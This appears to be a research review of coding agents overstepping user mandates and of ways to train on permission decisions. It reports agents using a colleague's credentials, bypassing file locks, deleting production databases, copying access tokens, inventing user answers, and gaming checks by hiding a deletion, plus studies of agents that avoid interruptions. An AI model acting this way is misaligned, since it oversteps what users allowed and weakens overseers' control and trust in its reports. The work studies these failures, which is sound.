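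For each request, the study defined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording. Two trained annotators independently agreed on this set for about 91% of the 240 original requests and settled the rest by discussion. Paraphrasing brought the total to 720 episodes across eight domains, with precise, moderate and vague versions of each request. Seven models completed 90,720 main runs on these episodes, including runs that tested several prompt changes meant to reduce overreach.

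Without any such attempt, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary, or about 0.7 extra calls per episode. They made almost no extra calls on precise requests, but about 2.7 times the minimum number of calls on vague ones. DeepSeek-v3, the model with the lowest ratio, also missed the most tools that the task needed, so its low ratio probably reflects a tendency to call fewer tools overall rather than better judgement about scope.

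Zhang and colleagues offer a simple account of why extra calls happen. Let *q* be the chance that the request needs a particular tool, *m* the cost of leaving out a tool that it needs, and *u* the cost of calling one that it doesn't. Leaving the tool out has an expected cost of *qm*, and calling it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*u*. Calling is therefore the better choice whenever

*q* > *u* / (*u* + *m*).

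If omitting a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. If unnecessary calls do no harm, it should call any tool that might help. The paper presents this as an interpretation, and its experiments do not show that models weigh the two errors this way. But it suggests how training could go wrong. A reward for finishing the task penalises omissions, but when nobody objects during a session, nothing penalises the extra calls.

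The literal standard is stricter than what people want. Human raters judged 71.2% of 340 extra calls unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. They judged 93.3% unwanted when the request was precise, but only 63.9% when it was vague. A developer who labelled every extra call as overreach would therefore be wrong most often on vague requests, where agents make most of their extra calls.

The extra calls almost disappeared when the prompt listed exactly the tools that the request needed. When the list included additional tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were, and a broad allow rule may have the same effect. Asking the models to justify each planned call made matters slightly worse, raising the ratio on moderate and vague requests from 2.28 to 2.42. An agent's explanation in the trace is therefore poor evidence that the user wanted the action.

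### Continuing real sessions

Both of these benchmarks use invented tasks, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from 100 real sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection. They cut each session partway through and had a second model continue it by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. The second model steered the agent towards one of three situations: a user who only asks questions, a rejected login when a nearby file contains a colleague's working credentials, or a locked file that the agent needs to edit.

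Three recent models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced 900 continuations in total. A judge model scored how far the agent had gone beyond its mandate on a scale of 1 to 10, and the averages were between 1.38 and 1.53. About seven in ten continuations scored 1. No agent said outright that it was being tested, though an agent voiced some suspicion in five continuations.

The averages are low, but agents showed the behavior Lim and Neo were looking for in anywhere from 1% to 94% of continuations, depending on the model and the situation. Agents used the colleague's credentials in only 1% to 6% of continuations. In the locked-file situation, a written prohibition in the project's instructions stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from getting around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so in some continuations.

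How much overreach occurs in sessions without permission prompts therefore depends heavily on how often real work puts an agent in such situations. People may turn off the prompts for simple, isolated projects where little can go wrong, or for long tasks where the agent meets many obstacles. None of these studies shows which is more common, so total overreach can't be calculated by multiplying the benchmark rates by the number of sessions without prompts.

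### Objections in real sessions

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial traps, but they show overreach only where somebody reacted to it. Tang and colleagues found about eight episodes of overreach per 100 sessions, not counting those that developers silently rejected or fixed by hand.

The records that Tang and colleagues discarded give some idea of how much overreach drew no visible objection. A first pass by a language model produced 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected 13,778. In 14.97% of the rejected records, or about 2,060, the agent had done something unrequested and the developer had shown no displeasure. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes of overreach that the study kept. If half of these 2,060 actions were out of scope, developers visibly objected to about 61% of the overreach in the two groups combined, and if all of them were, the share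 would be 44%.

Some of those developers were surely happy with the extra work, and others may not have noticed it. The 2,060 is also an incomplete count, because the first pass had instructions to skip unrequested actions that drew no objection.

The developers in Baumann and colleagues' study pushed back in nearly half of all turns, but they may have examined the agent's work less closely when they delegated more of it. They kept 65.0% of the agent's code when the agent wrote nearly everything they committed, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves.

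Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when the work was shared, which is some evidence against a general loss of attention. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 committed lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second. Plausibly, people who delegate everything still try out the result and complain when it fails, but read less of the code. The two groups may also have been building different things, so lower scrutiny remains a guess.

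Neither study separates sessions by permission mode, so the share of overreach that draws an objection could be lower in sessions that nobody was watching.

### Feedback that survives without prompts

When prompts are off, users can't deny an action, but they can still react in other ways. These reactions all come later than a denial would have, and each is either less closely tied to a single action or covers fewer kinds of overreach.

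| Signal | How late it comes | What it points to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Seconds or minutes, while the agent is still working | The last few actions, or the general direction of the work | Quick actions, and sessions nobody is watching |
| Complaint | The next message, or many turns later | A result the user noticed, and sometimes a named action | Overreach that the user doesn't see or fixes without comment |
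| Reverted change | Minutes to weeks | Particular files or lines | Data the agent read, messages it sent, and deletions outside version control |
| Discarded code | When the user commits the work | Particular lines, without a reason | Everything the agent did other than write code |
| Later incident | Hours to months | Often one command, once somebody has investigated | Overreach that did no serious harm |

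Of these, only an interruption can still prevent the action, and it has to be fast. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, the median turn took about 20 seconds, and deleting a branch takes about one second. The clearest interruptions may also depend on the agent pausing. The agent's last call was a request to leave planning and start work in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, although such requests make up only 0.1% of all calls. Interrupting at that point is practically refusing the plan, which a user can't do if the agent never stops to present one.

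Complaints are much more common, but somebody has to work out which action they refer to. In one session from the study by Tang and colleagues, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a request for a change and altered the shape of the whole presentation. The developer then said that all of it should be in widescreen landscape. That complaint mentions only the format, so to get a scope label from the exchange, a reader has to see that the original question never authorised an edit.

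This gets harder as turns grow longer. The collection by Baumann and colleagues contains almost nine tool calls for every user message. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, examined 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and found that the agent worked through long loops between infrequent user messages. Their totals come to about 59 model calls per session, with about one tool call per model call. When a user returns after a long loop and writes "this isn't what I wanted", that label applies to the whole loop.

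The agent's own report can also delay or prevent a complaint. Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a judge model to look for misleading claims of success and found severe cases in 1.8% of the sessions it checked from the same public collection. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user noticed in the next message, but a trace that ended before then would have contained written authorisation that nobody had given.

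A developer can have a language model search old sessions for complaints, as Kim and colleagues did to find actions that users had corrected, objected to or undone. Their simulated users also treat outcomes that drew no objection as implicitly accepted. That is reasonable for imitating how a person would respond to an agent, but a developer who used the same rule to label which actions were in scope would mark the deletion of `release-1.4` as approved until someone noticed it.

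Reverted changes are a more precise marker, because version control records which lines somebody restored. They may be especially useful for identifying overreach. Tang and colleagues found that, among episodes that visibly reached a resolution, developers took over the work themselves in 13.3% of those involving overreach, the highest share for any kind of problem in the study. They suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to roll back. But an undo that nobody mentions appears only in a record of the files, and many traces contain only the conversation.

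The reason for a revert may not show whether the agent overreached. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) cites research in which overengineering was a leading reason for reverting code written by agents. An overengineered solution may include features nobody requested, which is overreach, or it may be a needlessly complicated version of what the user requested.

Discarded code is plentiful, but it is an even vaguer sign of overreach. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote before committing the rest. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most deletions were real rejections. But people delete code because it is wrong, because they have changed their minds or because they never wanted it, and only the last reason concerns scope.

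Incidents are rare, but somebody usually finds the exact command that caused the damage. Qu and colleagues cite two well-known cases. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 database records, and in 2026 an agent in Cursor erased the production database of a company named PocketOS together with its backup. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, or 0.07% of the total. In most of those, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. A model trained only on such cases might learn to avoid catastrophes without learning much about the limits of an ordinary task.

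Developers can look for overreach before it causes damage by monitoring agent traffic, and according to Lim and Neo, Anthropic and OpenAI both do this internally. In one case OpenAI reported from its monitoring, a user had asked a model to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. A monitor can label an action in an ungated trace even if the user never reacted, though the label rests on an estimate of what the user had authorised. Outside researchers can't see this traffic, and the makers of many openly available models have no such monitoring.

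### Late labels and missing ones

Sessions without permission prompts still contain scope labels, but the labels come later, are harder to match to particular actions, and cover some kinds of overreach much better than others. There is a fair chance that a user will complain about an unwanted code change or revert it. Overreach that doesn't change the code, such as reading a private file or deleting something on a server, may get no label at all.

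The deletion of `release-1.4` belongs to the second kind. The command finishes before the programmer can interrupt it. The agent reports that the old branches are gone, so the programmer sees nothing obvious to complain about. Deleting a branch changes no lines of code, so there are none to revert or discard. The first sign of trouble may come three months later, when the support team needs the branch for a customer who still runs that version. By then the session may already be in a training set, and the complaint will probably be in a message between colleagues that no agent sees.

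A developer could try to compensate by removing every session that contains an objection. Suppose 5% of ungated sessions include overreach and users object in half of those. Removing the sessions with objections would lower the share with overreach from 5% to about 2.6%. The remaining cases, which drew no objections, would all count as good work in the training set.

These studies do not show whether a model trained on such a set would overreach more. The benchmarks measured what existing agents do, and the studies of real sessions measured how people reacted. None of them compared the behaviour of a model trained on ungated traces with that of a model trained on other data.

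## How can permission decisions be turned into a training signal?

Suppose a programmer refuses an agent's request to run `git push origin --delete release-1.4` and types, "Leave the server alone, support still uses release-1.4." The agent then requests `git branch -d release-1.4`, which removes only the copy on the programmer's machine, and the programmer allows it. The trace contains a refused action, an explanation and an accepted action. A developer could train a separate model to predict such refusals, penalise the agent for the refused request, train it to prefer the accepted action, or train it to act as if it had heard the explanation in advance. The choice strongly affects what the agent learns about server branches.

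### Predicting the user's answer

Permission decisions can train a separate predictor without changing the agent. The predictor takes a request and its context and estimates *p*, the probability that the user would deny the request. Training requires examples of both approvals and denials, but not users' reasons for them. It minimises a penalty of −log *p* for each denial and −log(1 − *p*) for each approval. In logistic regression, one of the simplest predictors, *p* depends on a weighted sum of features, such as whether the command reaches a server. Each answer shifts the weights in proportion to the predictor's error. If the predictor gave the deletion of `release-1.4` a 10% chance of denial, the programmer's denial would shift the weights nine times as far as an approval would have.

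In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to train on permission decisions, using agents that were learning Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe as the researchers had defined it, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over and prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

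The first Road Runner classifier failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to die at the top of the screen that looked unlike the classifier's examples. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Although the researchers had labelled the 20,000 frames themselves and knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe, their labelling mistakes had a large effect. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

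Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the labelling takes. They multiplied the time per decision by the number of decisions per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and at that rate the labelling would have taken 110 days.

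Permission prompts are closer to the second case, because overreach is probably rare. If 0.5% of requests are out of scope and users deny 13.6% of those, as in the earlier calculation, collecting 120 denials of real overreach would take about 176,000 prompts.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations. They predicted people's answers by combining a language model, which read a person's earlier answers, with a method that draws on the answers of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% when there was no history for the person. A history of one to four queries improved accuracy by 10.8%.

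These results concern data sharing. Accuracy would be a poor measure for coding agents because, at Claude Code's approval rate, a program that always predicted "approve" would be 97% accurate but never stop an action. Developers would have to check how many denials a predictor anticipates and how often it predicts a denial for an action the user would approve.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent built with such a predictor. The predictor uses logistic regression on 13 features, including the size of a change and the number of earlier approvals and denials, and updates its weights after each developer decision. Depending on the score, the harness runs an action silently, runs it and lists it for later inspection, or asks first. The harness doesn't pass the score to the language model, so the agent could keep proposing the same deletion while the harness gets better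 at catching it.

In a small test, the researchers gave Hedwig 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer and had it complete two programming tasks with 11 write operations. A judge model marked four of those operations as needing a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written into its instruction file, asked about two of the four. With a permissive developer's history, Hedwig asked four times, although the judge model marked no check-ins as necessary.

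### Subtracting reward for a denial

To change the agent itself, a developer can make denials costly in reinforcement learning. If *R* is the reward for an attempt at the task, *n* the number of requests the user denied and λ the size of the penalty, the new reward is

*R*′ = *R* − λ*n*.

The developer needs a record of which requests were denied, but neither an explanation nor an accepted alternative.

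Suppose the model attempts the branch cleanup four times, earning a reward of 1 for finishing each time, and requests the server deletion in one attempt. With λ = 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.75. The attempt with the denial is 0.75 below the average, so it lowers the probability of every action in it, including the harmless command that lists the branches. The other three attempts begin with the same command and are each 0.25 above the average, so together they raise that command's probability by the same amount, and the effects cancel out. The remaining effect is on the actions that differed between attempts, including the denied request.

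This comparison needs several attempts at the same task, but a real programmer asks for the cleanup only once. A developer can instead run the task repeatedly in a simulated environment, using a predictor of the programmer's answers in place of the programmer. The penalty can then be no more accurate than the predictor.

Another option is to attach the penalty to a single step. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained robots with a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervened and 0 for every other step. On simulated control tasks, this worked on average two to three times as well as the best methods that imitated the person's corrections. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. Reinforcement learning can pass some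 of the penalty back to the steps that led there. In the branch cleanup, one such step might be the agent's decision to look for old branches on the server at all.

Penalizing an agent for each intervention works only if people intervene more often when an action is bad. Even then, the penalty teaches the agent only what to avoid. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander whose supervisor intervened only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned never to land.

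They recommend adding a cost for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. Let φ(*a*) be the probability that the user denies action *a*, π₀ the model before this training and ω the weight of the added cost. For a single decision, the objective is to maximise the average of −φ(*a*) minus ω times the KL divergence between π and π₀, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The solution is

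π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) · exp(−φ(*a*)/ω).

Training changes the model's behavior only where users object. Suppose the model originally chose the server deletion 60% of the time, ω is 0.1 and users never deny the alternatives. If users deny the deletion 60% of the time, its probability falls to about 0.4%. If they deny it 13.6% of the time, its probability falls only to 28%. A model that learned to choose the deletion in ungated sessions would therefore still choose it fairly often if users seldom noticed the request.

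Saunders and colleagues also found that agents never stopped causing catastrophes when these were penalised but not blocked. The Pong agent forgot that the forbidden zone was bad, entered it again and had to relearn this. The researchers concluded that the blocker should stay in place after training.

Companies can already feed users' reactions into this kind of training quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns live users' responses into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The article does not mention answers to permission prompts.

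### Pairing the refused action with the accepted one

The accepted action shows the model what to do instead. A standard method for learning from such comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same context *h*. Let *a*⁺ be the accepted action, *a*⁻ the refused one and π₀ the model before training. The loss is

*L* = −log σ( β [ log(π(*a*⁺ | *h*) / π₀(*a*⁺ | *h*)) − log(π(*a*⁻ | *h*) / π₀(*a*⁻ | *h*)) ] ),

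where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss is about 0.69 at first, because the model hasn't changed and the bracket is zero. It falls as the model comes to favour deleting the local copy over deleting the branch on the server. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so training can also reduce the loss by making both actions less likely, as long as the refused one falls faster.

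The programmer accepted the local deletion after explaining the limit, so the two actions don't have quite the same context. The developer has to move the accepted action back to the point where the agent made the refused request and check that it would have made sense there. If the agent had instead given up on the branch after the denial and run the project's tests, training on the pair would teach it to prefer testing to deleting branches, which has nothing to do with scope. An edit at the prompt avoids this problem because the user replaces the original command in the same context.

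Reflexive approvals affect preference pairs less than they affect labels for single actions. If the programmer had approved the server deletion without thinking, there would have been no refused action and so no pair. Pairs can also be useful when the denial was not about scope. If the programmer refused the deletion and then allowed it once the agent had saved a copy, a model can learn a safer method from the pair, provided the accepted side includes saving the copy.

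One pair, like a single denial, fits several rules. The developer would need more pairs to tell those rules apart, including some from users who named a server branch and wanted the agent to delete it.

### Training on the user's explanation

Unlike either click, the programmer's sentence rules out the whole server. Cursor has used a training method that could use such sentences. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that in long sessions, one final reward gives the model little information about which of hundreds of steps went wrong. For a step that needs improvement, the developers therefore write a short hint and insert it into the context at that point. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that step only.

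In one common form, with *k* as the hint, the training reduces

KL( π(· | *h*) ‖ π_teacher(· | *h*, *k*) ).

The probabilities below are invented, but they show what the programmer's explanation might do as a hint:

| Next step | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the branch on the server | 60% | 2% |
| Delete only the local copy | 25% | 58% |
| Ask about the server | 15% | 40% |

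The method needs a context and a usable hint. The user doesn't have to accept an alternative, because the hinted model supplies one. Cursor gives calls to nonexistent tools, coding style and communication as examples of behaviours it corrected, but doesn't say in the post that it has used denials.

The programmer's explanation also mentions that support still uses the branch, which the agent could not have known. A model that learns to act as though it knew this will be guessing in the next project, where the old release branches may no longer be in use. Another programmer with the same request might have explained, "The server too, we dropped those versions." A student trained to match the average of the two teachers could end up deleting server branches about half the time. A developer could rewrite both explanations as advice that follows from the visible context: "The request doesn't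 say whether shared branches count, so ask before deleting them."

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, automated the production of hints. After each agent action, a judge model reads what happened next, including any reply from the user, and gives the action a score of +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a meaningful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. Training adds the two losses together:

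*L* = *w*₁ *L*_reward + *w*₂ *L*_hint,

with both weights set to 1 by default. A bare "no" would contribute only through the first term, while the programmer's explanation would contribute through both.

They tested this with simulated users who wanted answers in a particular style, such as a teacher who wanted warm comments. When one model learned from three such users together, using both rewards and hints, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy them without a reminder. Rewards alone took 14.1 sessions. Hints alone took 29.7, because many replies contained no usable correction. With a larger model, choosing hints at random raised the average from about 12.5 sessions to 16.1, no better than rewards alone. Explained denials could take longer to learn from, because the scope of a task is much harder to infer from a reply than a preference for warm comments.

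Some of what users explain should probably stay out of the model's weights. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections into stored rules and leaves the model unchanged. Each rule records when it applies and, where possible, comes with a check that the harness can run on the agent's work. "Leave the server alone" could become a rule for this one project, with a check that blocks commands that delete branches there. The programmer can withdraw the rule once version 1.4 is no longer supported, which would be much harder if it were in the weights.

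The checks matter because agents often disregard their rules. Zhou and colleagues drew 29 preferences from corrections in real coding sessions and tested six models on later tasks. The agents complied with 31.6% of the preferences with no rules, 55.0% with the full set of rules in context, and 70.1% when the rules had a defined scope and a check. So an agent may repeat many refused actions even if the harness reminds it of every earlier denial.

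### Do lessons from denials carry over?

A developer wants the denial of one Git command to improve the agent's behaviour with email and databases too. The best evidence on whether training carries over like this comes from a different kind of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

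They then had the model write new responses under instructions that encouraged it to think about its obligations, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant declined the bad option in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on that set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas matched the results of training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times the size, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

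Refused commands without explanations resemble the first set, because they show the right decision but not the reason for it. This suggests writing the reason into the training example: "The request doesn't say whose branches it covers. Colleagues may depend on the ones on the server, so I'll delete the local ones and ask about the rest." A language model could draft the reason from the user's explanation. If the user gave none, the model would have to guess, and a wrong guess could generalize as widely as a correct one.

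The comparison with scope is imperfect because blackmail is wrong in almost any project, whereas deleting a server branch is wrong only if the user didn't authorise it. Kutasov and colleagues also worked mainly with two sizes of Claude model and say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

They also report that, at the time of the original failure, almost all of Claude's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools, and the good behaviour did not carry over reliably to agents that used them. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations helped, even though the tools were irrelevant to the requests. Similarly, an agent trained only on denials from a terminal might still overreach in a browser. A developer could test for this by training an agent on denials of Git commands and measuring how often it overreaches in email and online purchases.

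### What silence can teach

Most actions draw no reaction from the user, so a method that learned from silence would have far more data. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treated silence as weak approval. A person supervised a small self-driving car and took over when it drove badly. The paper assumed that the supervisor considered certain situations and actions good enough, left the car alone while it stayed within that set, and took over as soon as it left.

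The car learned a score *Q* for each action in each situation, with higher scores for worse actions. When the supervisor did not take over, the loss was max(0, *Q* − *B*), which penalized scores above a threshold *B*. For the last steps before a takeover, the loss was max(0, *B* − *Q*), which penalized scores below the threshold. A third loss trained the car to copy what the supervisor did after taking over.

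Cars drove more smoothly when they also learned from silence, meaning the periods when the human did not take over. A car that learned only from takeovers avoided collisions after fewer examples, but it weaved jerkily because most of its examples were emergency recoveries. It scored 0.0217 on the study's measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the car that also learned from silence and 0.0114 for a human driver. An agent that learned only from denials might similarly become good at recovering from refusals but learn little about ordinary work.

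The same losses would give the command that lists branches a low cost and the refused deletion a high one. In a session with the prompts turned off, however, the deletion would run without objection, so it would also get a low cost. The car's supervisor saw every movement and could take over before a crash, but a programmer who has turned off the prompts may not be watching, and the deletion is too quick to interrupt and easy to miss afterwards.

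The loss of information is easy to calculate. Let *v* be the chance that the user is watching and able to react, and let *c* and *f* again be the chances that such a user objects to an out-of-scope and an in-scope action. Silence then multiplies the odds that an action is out of scope by

(1 − *vc*) / (1 − *vf*).

With Yan's rates of 0.60 and 0.06, the multiplier is 0.43 if the user is always watching, 0.89 if the user watches a fifth of the time, and 1 if nobody is watching, in which case silence provides no evidence about scope. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues found that the car failed to learn when its supervisor almost never intervened, and they acknowledge that their method requires an alert and consistent person.

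A developer could try to estimate *v* from the trace. *MILE* (2025), a later method for robots, models how interventions come about so that it can interpret their absence. For a coding agent, a message typed during the agent's turn would be evidence that the user was there, and an hour without input would be evidence that they were not. Actions taken while the user was away should count as unlabelled.

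### Telling the model which setting applies

A developer who trains on sessions with different permission settings can include the setting in the context, so that the model learns π(*a* | *h*, *m*), where *m* is the setting. The training text for each session might begin with a line such as "All checks are off" or "The user reviews each command." The only extra data the developer needs is a reliable record of the setting, which Codex's logs provide but Claude Code's decision events do not.

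Suppose an agent doing a cleanup deletes server branches in 80% of the training examples from sessions without permission prompts. In sessions with prompts, it does so in 30% of the examples left after the developer removes refused requests. If 60% of all the examples come from sessions without prompts, a model that imitates the mixture without knowing whether prompts were on will delete server branches 60% of the time. A model that knows whether they were on can learn the two rates separately.

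Telling the model during training whether permission prompts were on keeps habits from sessions without prompts out of sessions with them. But a model truthfully told that all checks are off would delete server branches 80% of the time, in sessions where nobody can stop it. The developer could instead mark each example with a code that shows only how well people had supervised it, and always run the finished model with the code for well-supervised work. The model might also come to associate the code with other differences between the sessions, since people who turn off the prompts may do different work.

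A developer could also train on careful behaviour from supervised sessions with "All checks are off" placed in front of it. An appendix by Kutasov and colleagues offers some support for this. They placed an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved responses during training, and report that this reduced misbehaviour more than training without the instruction. The permission setting is a much milder cue, so it needs its own test. A developer could train three models on the same traces, one without the setting, one with the true setting and one with careful examples labelled as ungated, and then compare how often each overreaches with permission prompts off.

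### Building cases that need no denials

Developers can also construct situations in which they know the scope in advance. For the branch cleanup, they could create a copy of a project with several old branches, ask the model to clean up, and have a program check afterwards whether `release-1.4` still exists on the server. A simple reward is

*R* = (share of unwanted branches removed) − λ · (1 if `release-1.4` is gone, otherwise 0).

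The label doesn't depend on anyone's attention or require anyone to deny a request. The model can attempt the case many times, so the developer can compare attempts, which a live session doesn't allow. The developer should also include a matching case in which the user names `release-1.4` and asks the agent to delete it from the server. Without that case, the model could earn the full reward by never touching a server.

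Training on constructed cases can also go wrong. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. An agent in the branch task might similarly delete `release-1.4` and restore it before the final check, so that the check misses the deletion. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases close to a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, so developers need to keep some kinds of overreach out of training and use them only for testing.

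Users' denials can suggest limits that the designers of such cases would not have thought of. A designer learns from the programmer's explanation that an inactive release branch may still matter to a support team, and can put that fact in a document in the simulated project, where the agent will find it if it looks. The model can then earn the reward by checking who uses a branch before deleting it, without having to guess a fact that only the user knew. Each of Anthropic's 52 confirmed overeager actions could be the starting point for hundreds of cases. If the user had refused for an unrelated reason, the designer could discard the idea before it affected the model.

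## Could a model learn to avoid the prompt instead of respecting the limit?

When the programmer refuses to let the agent delete the server branch `release-1.4`, the denial marks that action as unwanted, but it also leaves the cleanup incomplete, so the agent may lose the reward for finishing it. From many such attempts, a model could learn that deleting server branches needs the programmer's permission. It could also learn that refusals reduce its reward, and come to favour actions that are less likely to be refused. These lessons lead to the same behaviour only if every out-of-scope action brings up a prompt, but most of an agent's tool calls probably never reach a user.

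### When an interruption becomes part of the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its operator thought outdoor work was more important and never meant to discourage it.

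Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes the goal as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

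Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic methods, both keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward to expect from action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target. The target adds the reward *r* just received to an estimate for the next situation *s*′, which a factor γ below 1 discounts:

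- Q-learning: *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in *s*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action that actually ran in *s*′

Suppose the robot has just gone outside and γ is close to 1. Q-learning uses the value of carrying a box, so its target is close to 1 even if a shutdown follows. Sarsa uses the shutdown when one occurs, so its estimate settles near 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one imposed on it.

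The proofs hold only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so the operator can't interrupt it every time from the start. A user who always refuses one kind of permission request breaks this condition.

### A denial as a modified action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this work to any case where the action that runs may differ from the one the agent chose. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The paper adds *P*(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* runs in state *s* when the agent follows policy π. The agent chooses from the state alone, without seeing the modification, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes explicit when it restates the model.

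A denial fits this model if it replaces the requested action with doing nothing. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the chance that the user denies *a*, with φ = 0 for doing nothing. Then

*P*(*a* | π, *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) · (1 − φ(*s*, *a*)) for every real action, and

*P*(nothing | π, *s*) = π(nothing | *s*) + Σ π(*a* | *s*) · φ(*s*, *a*).

If the agent requests the server deletion 60% of the time and the user denies 13.6% of those requests, the deletion runs 51.8% of the time and the user blocks it 8.2% of the time.

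Langlois and Everitt analysed four learning methods. They call the ordinary version of Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa" and the corrected version "Virtual Sarsa".

| Method | What it learns from | Response to interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available next | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the agent would have chosen next | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that actually ran next | Avoids situations where they are likely, but ignores them when choosing the current action |
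| Direct reward maximisation | The total reward of the whole attempt | Adapts fully, in the current action and in later situations |

They tested the methods in an invented environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. Either way, it can complete the task honestly or exploit the flaw for one extra point. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 for real. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

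Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. An evolution strategy, which maximises reward directly, earned the most reward by behaving honestly in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

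Indifference to interventions can also lead an agent to harm itself. In another test, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The agents that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored every change to their actions, including the randomness caused by drinking.

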